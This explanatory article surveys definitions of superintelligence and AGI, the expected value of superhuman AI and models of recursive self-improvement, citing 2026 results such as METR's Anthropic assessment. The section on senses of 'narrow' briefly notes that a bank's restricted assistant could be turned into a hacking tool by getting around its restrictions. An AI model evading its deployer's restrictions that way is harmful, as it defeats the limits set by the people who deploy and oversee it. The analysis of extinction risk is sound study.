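# The value of superintelligence and the risks of narrower AI

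## What do superintelligence, general intelligence and narrow AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a contract or predicting the shape of a protein. Researchers often sort these machines by how much of that work one machine can do. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or field. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform most of the cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. In a machine, it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, is a system that greatly exceeds the best people in practically every field of thought.

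Many people who argue about AI assume that its great benefits and great dangers will both come only with superintelligence. Testing that assumption requires careful definitions, because people use "intelligence" for several properties and "narrow" for at least three.

### Bostrom's definition

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it has any experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although both can do things that no single person can, they do many other things worse than one person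 does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the idea of "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet we don't consider squirrels smarter than people. Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale, but Bostrom's definition doesn't need one. It requires only that a machine greatly outperform people in nearly every field, and each field can be compared separately. Kelly's remaining objection is a forecast that engineering trade-offs will stop any one machine from beating people at everything, which evidence can settle.

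### Performance, breadth and autonomy

Calling a machine intelligent can mean that it does a task well, that it does many tasks, or that it works without a person directing it. A machine can easily have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a chess engine plays extremely well but does nothing else, while a robot vacuum cleaner can work for hours unsupervised with little skill at anything.

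*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) arranges the first two properties in a grid. It grades performance by comparison with people and divides breadth into narrow and general. The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate in English. The table gives some of the paper's examples and adds one general model from November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

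| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Empty in 2023; Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026 |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers; image generators | Empty |
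| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (the board game Go) | Empty |
| Superhuman: better than every person | Stockfish (chess); AlphaFold (protein structure) | Artificial superintelligence: empty |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it can be Competent overall and superhuman at a few things. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most", though they guess that the share would be very high but below 100%, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

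That partly explains the confusion over AGI in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Google DeepMind says AGI is close. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since the time when only technical papers used it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

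It takes a lot of judgement to place a system such as Claude Fable 5.2 in one of these categories. Mollick (2026) asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answered "almost". He had it rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering all 35 major works on Auden's list, and neither Mollick nor the other AI systems he used to check it found a major error. But the first version was joyless and the next was childish, and the model did not identify either fault until he complained.

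Competent AGI seems the most defensible rating on that evidence, though performance on many individual tasks is much higher. Someone could still argue for the lower rating of Emerging, because Morris and colleagues say a general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

The leading models of late 2026 are very able but uneven. They have helped settle famous open problems in mathematics, yet they get some questions wrong that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, for instance how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant. The test was built from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it makes mistakes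 look more common than they are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI also tried six models on its own day-to-day work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

The grid is coarse in two places. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that breadth has more than two levels, and their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a graded scale instead. The Superhuman row is a bigger problem for anyone asking what superintelligence would be worth. It puts a system that slightly outperforms every person in the same cell as one that far outperforms them, whereas Bostrom's definition requires the larger margin. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* names the lower part of this range, where AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically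 meaningful tasks. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) likewise treats general intelligence as a continuum that extends from AGI to superintelligence.

The grid does not include autonomy. Morris and colleagues gave it a separate scale, which runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as a fully autonomous agent. (An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions.) Better models make more autonomy workable, but people decide how much to grant. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point with an example in which one agent operates at five levels of autonomy. The model, its tools and its surroundings stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

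In 2023 Morris and colleagues thought full autonomy was likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, but developers have tried to achieve it sooner. When Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business for him, it screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, began scheduling its own tasks and prompted him for permission to start sending public records requests. He settled for a demonstration at that point, so nobody knows whether it could have run the business.

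### Three senses of "narrow"

Some systems are narrow by design. Stockfish plays chess and AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and neither can draft an email, whatever instructions it is given.

A general model can also be narrow in strength if it attempts nearly everything but excels in only a few fields. Pesce (2026), in *Relative Superintelligence*, uses "relative superintelligence" for cases where a model surpasses every living expert in such a field, and gives the example of a model that found thousands of security flaws that decades of human review had missed. He reserves "actual" superintelligence for a system that is superhuman in all domains. Models differ in where they excel. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared two leading general models on Epoch AI's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the record for mathematics at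 170, but scored 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gap is small, and a model's next version may have different strengths.

A general model can also be narrow in what it is permitted to do. A bank might use one to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The model could write software or discuss virology, but the bank has told it not to and has given it no tools for moving money. Companies that deploy AI now treat permission separately from capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for grading how much autonomy an organisation gives its agents, warns against tying the grades to particular model capabilities or test scores, which soon go out of date.

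A few years ago it did little harm to blur these senses. Every example that Morris and colleagues rated Expert or higher in 2023 was a specialised system. Now general models do much of the strongest specialised work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 gives the model 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security test. OpenAI offers the same model for filling in online forms and updating customer records. (On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, it scored 72.6%, so it is less dependable at the clerical work than at the mathematics.)

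A report that "narrow AI" has found a dangerous software flaw may therefore describe a general model that somebody used to examine software. The difference matters in practice because someone may be able to turn the bank's assistant into a hacking tool just by getting around the bank's restrictions, whereas turning Stockfish into one would require writing a different program. A proposal to build narrow AI and go no further is similarly unclear until its author says whether the AI must be narrow by design, which rules out general models, or only by permission, which allows a general model to run with restrictions on its use.

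### Capability, power and marginal returns

Intelligence is a general aptitude for solving problems, capability is what a system can do on a given task, and power is the ability to change the world. A crude program that controls the gates of a dam has more power than a brilliant model on a disconnected computer. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power is the property that matters for AI's effects on society.

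The value of greater intelligence depends largely on its marginal returns, the extra output that each additional unit of an input brings. Suppose a hospital doubles the computing power behind a diagnostic program three times, and correct diagnoses per hundred patients rise from 80 to 90, then to 95, then to 97. The marginal returns are 10, 5 and 2. They are diminishing, but even the last doubling gives two more patients in every hundred a correct diagnosis, which may well justify the cost of the electricity.

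How much the better diagnoses help patients depends on what the hospital can treat. So there are two curves, one showing how ability grows with computing power and the other showing how benefit grows with ability. Either can flatten while the other keeps climbing. Second Thoughts illustrates a flattening in benefit with a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein, all assigned to one project. They would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

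### Two independent questions

Would intelligence beyond the human level be worth much, or would costs, unpredictable events and slow steps elsewhere in the economy shrink the returns? Which serious harms can come from AI that is narrow, uneven or no smarter than people, and which need general intelligence? All four combinations of answers are consistent, though it is easy to answer both questions at once from a general feeling that AI is or isn't a big deal.

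| | Fears narrower AI | Does not much fear narrower AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects great value from superintelligence** | The largest benefits lie ahead, and existing systems can already do grave damage | Benefits and dangers both arrive with superintelligence |
| **Doubts that superintelligence would add much** | Further ability buys little, and a system that excels in one field is dangerous enough | AI resembles earlier technologies in what it gives and in the harm it does |

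Narayanan and Kapoor belong near the bottom right. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they dismiss the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent and expect AI's downsides, including inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies. They fit there only loosely, because they take accidents and misuse seriously, want societies to build resilience against catastrophe, and leave military AI out of their analysis.

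Pesce comes closer to the bottom left. He argues that past some level of ability nobody can check a model's work, so most organisations would gain nothing measurable from a stronger model. He also thinks that systems superhuman in a single field already exist and are too risky to distribute freely. The claim about checking goes too far, because a computer can verify a formal proof that no person could have found, but the two views are consistent.

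In 2023, Morris and colleagues roughly divided the risks of AI by how general and capable a system is. They expected the risks of narrow systems, and of general systems below the Expert level, to come more from what people do with them, and they associated most worries about human extinction with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. They also thought the order in which a system acquires its skills could matter, for example if a model becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

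Doubt about superintelligence can even be a reason to worry more about existing systems. If systems with near-human ability can achieve most of what more capable systems could, they can also cause most of the harm.

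## Why do many people expect superintelligence to be immensely valuable?

People who expect superintelligence to be immensely valuable usually reason that vaccines, engines and good laws come from thinking, so a machine that thinks better than any person could produce more of them. Some of the benefits they describe would require such a machine, but many others would need only machines that are as clever as a good professional and very cheap to run.

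### The last invention

The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War, gave the argument its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". (People who quote him often leave out his condition, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.)

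The value would be so large because Good's "last invention" could take over every kind of inventing. A vaccine prevents one disease, whereas a machine that can invent vaccines might prevent dozens. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that in 1978 medicine would make "giant strides every month". The machines would also have to give useful political and economic advice that year, partly to deal with the overpopulation and unemployment they had caused.

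The wrong date does little to weaken the argument. A more serious objection is that some problems may have no solution within reach. In a note to the 1962 essay, an editor warned that even a very able machine might take a very long time to make progress on some scientific questions. The editor's example was psychical research, though that field more likely lacks progress because there is nothing to find.

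Whether self-improvement would accelerate depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. But Good's claim about value holds even without an intelligence explosion, because even one machine that could out-invent every person would be worth a great deal.

### Speed, copying and quality of thought

A machine could have an advantage over people in how fast it thinks, how many copies of it can run, or how good its thoughts are. Only the last requires intelligence above the human level.

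Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, assumes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) that future models will work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, a model would do a person's year of reading, calculation and programming in about a week.

The ability to copy AI systems may matter even more. Training another surgeon takes more than a decade, but a company that has trained one model can run as many copies as its computers allow. Good noted that machines could also communicate so closely that a group of them would act as one, while human committees depend on "the slow medium of speech".

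In *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives an example of copying an AI. He imagines an AI software engineer that can do most tasks of up to a couple of days that a person with a few years' experience can do. It needs a lot of supervision and doesn't have the biggest new ideas. He then imagines a million of them, and similar agents in every other field of office work.

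None of that requires superintelligence. Suppose a country has one radiologist for every million people. A program that read scans as well as an average radiologist, for a few pence each, would transform health care there even if it had no insights that radiologists lack.

Numbers can't always replace talent, however. A thousand club players who conferred over every move would still lose at chess to Stockfish. Numbers help most when a right answer is easy to recognise. If one attempt in ten thousand at a proof succeeds, and a computer can check proofs, then ten thousand ordinary attempts may be as good as one brilliant one. Ten thousand drafts of a peace treaty would help much less, because there is no easy way to tell which is best.

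The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that better minds mattered most. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote that without them progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". But those riches would still be worth a lot to people who can't currently see a doctor.

### Does value rise faster than cost?

Altman goes much further, claiming that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He observes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step in intelligence takes several times the resources of the one before, and that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

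Ordinary exponential growth in value might not justify that conclusion. Suppose each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last and multiplies the value to society by five. Value then grows exponentially, but the value per dollar halves with every step. Under super-exponential growth, the multiplier keeps rising, perhaps from 5 to 10 to 20, so it eventually exceeds the tenfold rise in cost.

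Altman supports his first two observations by citing scaling laws, which predict how models improve as developers add computing power and data, and a 150-fold fall in the price of a token (a short piece of text) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He gives no evidence for the claim about value and doesn't explain how to measure that value.

He came closer to offering some later that year. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that scientists described themselves as two or three times more productive, and programmers as ten times. These are second-hand estimates of private productivity. Even if they are accurate, they describe the gain at one moment. Finding out whether the multiplier was rising would require measuring the value of AI at three or more levels of intelligence.

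It could well rise for a while. If a job has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job about once in 200 attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. A modest gain in reliability therefore makes a useless model useful. But a further improvement, to 99.9%, raises the success rate only to 95%, which leaves little more to gain on that job. For value to keep accelerating, better models would have to keep becoming capable of new and more valuable jobs. Altman may believe that they will, but he doesn't argue for it.

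### What it could do for medicine

Amodei gives a more careful account because he asks what a task needs besides intelligence. He proposes estimating the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists do for labour or capital. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer biologist, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve:

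- The outside world moves at its own speed, so experiments on cells and animals take time.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, and even an extremely able machine could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and institutions restrict what people will allow.
- The laws of physics are absolute.

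Intelligence can eventually get around some of these limits, for instance by devising a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. Amodei therefore rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little.

Amodei's best-known estimate is that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks and can run in millions of copies, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), his essay on AI's risks. He thinks such AI could eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

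The estimate depends on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks that many of them could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. And because many discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. But he is very sceptical that it could achieve a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

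This argument has merit, but its examples are all successes. Biologists have also had many clever ideas that failed in patients, and often only a trial could have shown that they would fail. The same people do keep making discoveries, but that may be partly because famous laboratories attract money and students.

Clinical trials are probably the biggest difficulty for the estimate. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the benefit was so clear. His argument is persuasive for diseases that develop quickly. But ageing takes decades, so researchers would need a reliable early sign that a drug was slowing it. Amodei says this is perhaps the most important thing missing.

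The estimate relies on the number of researchers as well as their genius. Amodei says discoveries could come ten times as fast if there were many more talented, creative researchers. AI could supply them without being better than the best people at anything.

### How much danger would the benefits justify?

Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence is the standard one, has used the promise of longer life to calculate how much risk people should accept. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die.

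He first assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He then supposes that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation medicine, and that everyone's annual risk of death would stay at about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's. Average remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

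Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it increases average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the cut-off falls to 33%. It goes back up to 67% if life after the launch would also be twice as good.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. The table gives some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends, depending on the initial risk and how fast safety research reduces it.

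| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

To see where these numbers come from, suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year reduces the risk to 18%, which saves 2 people in every 100 on average. However, about 2.5 people in every 100 die of ordinary causes that year. Four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses 2 people in every 100. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is eight months.

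The results depend strongly on how much people care about the distant future. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each successive year 3% less than the one before, the best choice becomes a delay of 29 years.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research would go fastest once researchers had the finished system to study. In many cases, the best strategy in these models is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

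In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that adding up years of life ignores other things people want, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. The reply was that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying.

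Bostrom's decision to count only people alive now makes a bigger difference. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay of a few years would not. Anyone who gives those generations much weight should therefore accept far less risk than his tables suggest. Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work and says his models don't by themselves imply any policy.

The calculation is also weak evidence that superintelligence would be valuable, because it assumes the medical benefits. Bostrom refers readers to earlier work on those benefits, including Amodei's essay. He acknowledges that the case for hurrying would be much weaker if effective anti-ageing treatments came from another source, such as specialised AI.

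### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

The strongest evidence that machines can have thoughts of the required quality comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the equations can sometimes "blow up". OpenAI proved that the speed of a fluid under a smooth outside force can become infinite in a finite time.

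*Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents searched for the proof for 88 hours, then spent 17 hours on formal verification, in which a computer checks every logical step. The search alone took about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one mathematician would work in about 440 years. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars and notes that the agents used an unreleased OpenAI model.

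Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem themselves, dispute the credit. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reported their allegation that OpenAI took advantage of leaked details of their research. Buckmaster also asked whether drafts he had entered into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, could have helped train the model. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to produce their own proof, which shows that blow-up can happen without any outside force.

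The dispute affects what the result demonstrates. If OpenAI's agents came up with the central idea, they thought of something better than generations of specialists had. If they were developing an idea that Buckmaster and Alpöge had already had, their main advantages may have been speed and numbers. Even then, AI might deserve some credit for the idea, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI.

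The proof has little practical use. Real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed. Aircraft engineers use computers to solve the equations approximately, and they will continue to. The ability to find such proofs is worth much more than this one proof. That ability should transfer best to work that a computer can check, such as proving that software can't crash or looking for weaknesses in a cipher.

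It is less clear how much the same ability would speed up medicine. Few of Amodei's limits apply to mathematics, since a mathematician doesn't need to wait for cells to grow, recruit patients or get a regulator's approval. A machine that can do ten years of mathematics in a week might still need ten years to find out whether a drug prevents dementia.

### How would it end poverty or stop climate change?

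Advocates of superintelligence are usually much vaguer about problems that are not mainly technical. Bostrom writes that it could help coordinate efforts to avoid war, but doesn't describe what it would do that diplomats can't. Altman expects astonishing economic growth but concedes that technology doesn't guarantee greater equality, which may require new ideas.

Amodei is more specific than either of them, but less confident here than he is about biology. He points out that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. If population stayed constant, that would raise income per person from $2,000 to more than $12,000 in ten years.

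The first half has some precedent, since several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after their governments made good decisions. But other governments could have copied those policies without AI, and many didn't. Amodei himself names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles, and officials who profit from a bad policy are unlikely to abandon it on an AI's advice.

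He expects AI to help with climate change by improving clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat. Countries find it hard to agree on cutting emissions because each pays the full cost of its own cuts, but everyone shares the benefits. If clean energy became the cheapest option, countries would adopt it out of self-interest. Superior intelligence could therefore help with some political problems by finding technologies that make agreement less necessary.

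Some sceptics add that machines capable of original scientific thought are still far off, so nobody should rely on them for urgent problems. The Navier–Stokes proof makes that hard to believe about mathematics, but it provides much less evidence about economic policy or diplomacy, where no computer can check whether an answer is right. Excellence in one field also doesn't guarantee competence in another, as the leading models of 2026 have fallen short of an employer's standards on everyday research work.

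A convincing case that superintelligence would be immensely valuable would identify where people are failing for lack of a good idea. Amodei can do this for malaria. People can catch the disease again after treatment, so a vaccine that they needed only once would make it much easier to eliminate. It is harder to say what idea is missing when a finance minister already knows which subsidies to cut but is afraid that cutting them will cause riots.

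## Does each further gain in machine intelligence cost more than the last?

For any one method of building AI, each equal gain in ability usually takes several times as much computing power as the one before. But developers also find better methods, which get more ability out of the same computers. If AI took over the search for better methods, progress might speed up even though each step was harder than the last.

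### The logarithmic pattern

Suppose a chess program gains 100 rating points every time its owner multiplies its computing power by ten. Going from 1 computer to 10 gains 100 points, and so does going from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. The first gain takes 9 extra computers, the second 90 and the third 900. The rating is a logarithmic function of the number of computers, *C*:

rating = *a* + 100 × log₁₀ *C*

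where *a* is the rating on one computer. Progress can look perfectly steady while this goes on. If the owner's stock of computers grows tenfold every two years, the program gains 50 points a year and a chart of its rating is a straight line, but the electricity bill grows exponentially.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured the effect of computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field, and it had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains. Economists typically assume a power law, which implies larger gains. Each tenfold increase in input might double output, for example, so each gain would be larger than the last.

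Thompson and colleagues thought further gains were becoming hard to afford because Moore's law was breaking down. Under that trend, the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, so users got exponentially more computing power without spending exponentially more.

Their figures are now out of date. AI companies have since kept their computing power growing largely by buying far more chips, and they have also changed what they use the chips for. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining at OpenAI barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

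The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Around then, developers began using much more reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, while the reasoning model o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

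A new method can hide the logarithmic pattern for a while because it starts out cheap. Suppose a company spends $99 million on pretraining a model and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total from $100 million to $109 million, which is good value if the model improves noticeably. The next tenfold increase raises the total to $199 million, and the one after that to about $1.1 billion. If all three increases bring the same gain, further gains soon become expensive again and the company needs another new method.

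### Could self-improvement overcome the pattern?

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open how large each successive improvement would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve minds.

Part of his evidence came from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but people can do vastly more with it, so a moderate increase in brainpower can sometimes bring an enormous return. This is suggestive at best, because much of what people can do comes from language and from knowledge that earlier generations left them. Evolution also shows how useful a bigger brain is without showing how hard it is to design one.

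The philosopher David Chalmers stated the assumption behind Good's chain more exactly in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on, the gains compound without limit. But if each gain is half the size of the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the machines keep improving forever without becoming more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

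The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that we should expect diminishing gains, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, a single slow step can hold back a whole research process, and physical resources run out. Computer chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s.

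But the chips kept getting denser at roughly the same rate because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Harder problems slow progress only if research effort fails to keep up. In AI, the researchers themselves could become cheaper and more numerous as the technology improves, which has never happened in chip design.

### A simple model of the race

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, defined so that doubling *A* does as much for ability as doubling the computing power. Let *E* be research effort. A simple model makes the percentage growth rate of *A*, written *g*, depend on both:

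*g* = *k* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *k* is a constant. λ measures how much additional effort speeds up research. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the speed, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Under the logarithmic pattern, every doubling of *A* adds the same amount of ability. Ability therefore rises at a steady rate if *g* is constant, and accelerates only if *g* rises.

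While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does it, *E* may rise in proportion to *A*, since better software gives a company more or abler researchers on the same computers. Putting *A* in place of *E* gives

*g* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table takes λ = 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling of *A* takes one year.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
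|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of *A* | Up 7% | Down 13% |
| Time taken by the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 3.5 years |
| Time taken by all ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns. In the left-hand column, the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for this, so each doubling in efficiency takes less time than the last. The formula gives infinite efficiency after about 15 years, but something outside the model would intervene before then. In the right-hand column, the software never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

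The accelerating case is also slower than the word "explosion" suggests. But if the first doubling took three months instead of a year, all ten would take less than two years.

AI researchers, human or otherwise, also need computing power, because they test ideas by training models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45. If effort *E* combines the two in the same way, labour grows with *A*, and the supply of computing power is fixed, then *E* grows only as *A*^0.55, and *E*^λ as *A*^0.33. Because 0.33 is less than 0.5, progress now slows down even in the case where it previously accelerated, and each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the one before.

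This may be too pessimistic. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, as long as small experiments are informative. But Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many of the best methods work only at large scale. Researchers would then need ever larger training runs to find them, and a fixed stock of chips would severely limit that search.

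### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

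Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it.

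Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The scores METR did publish can also be read less dramatically. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted them as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a milder acceleration fits the scores quite well.

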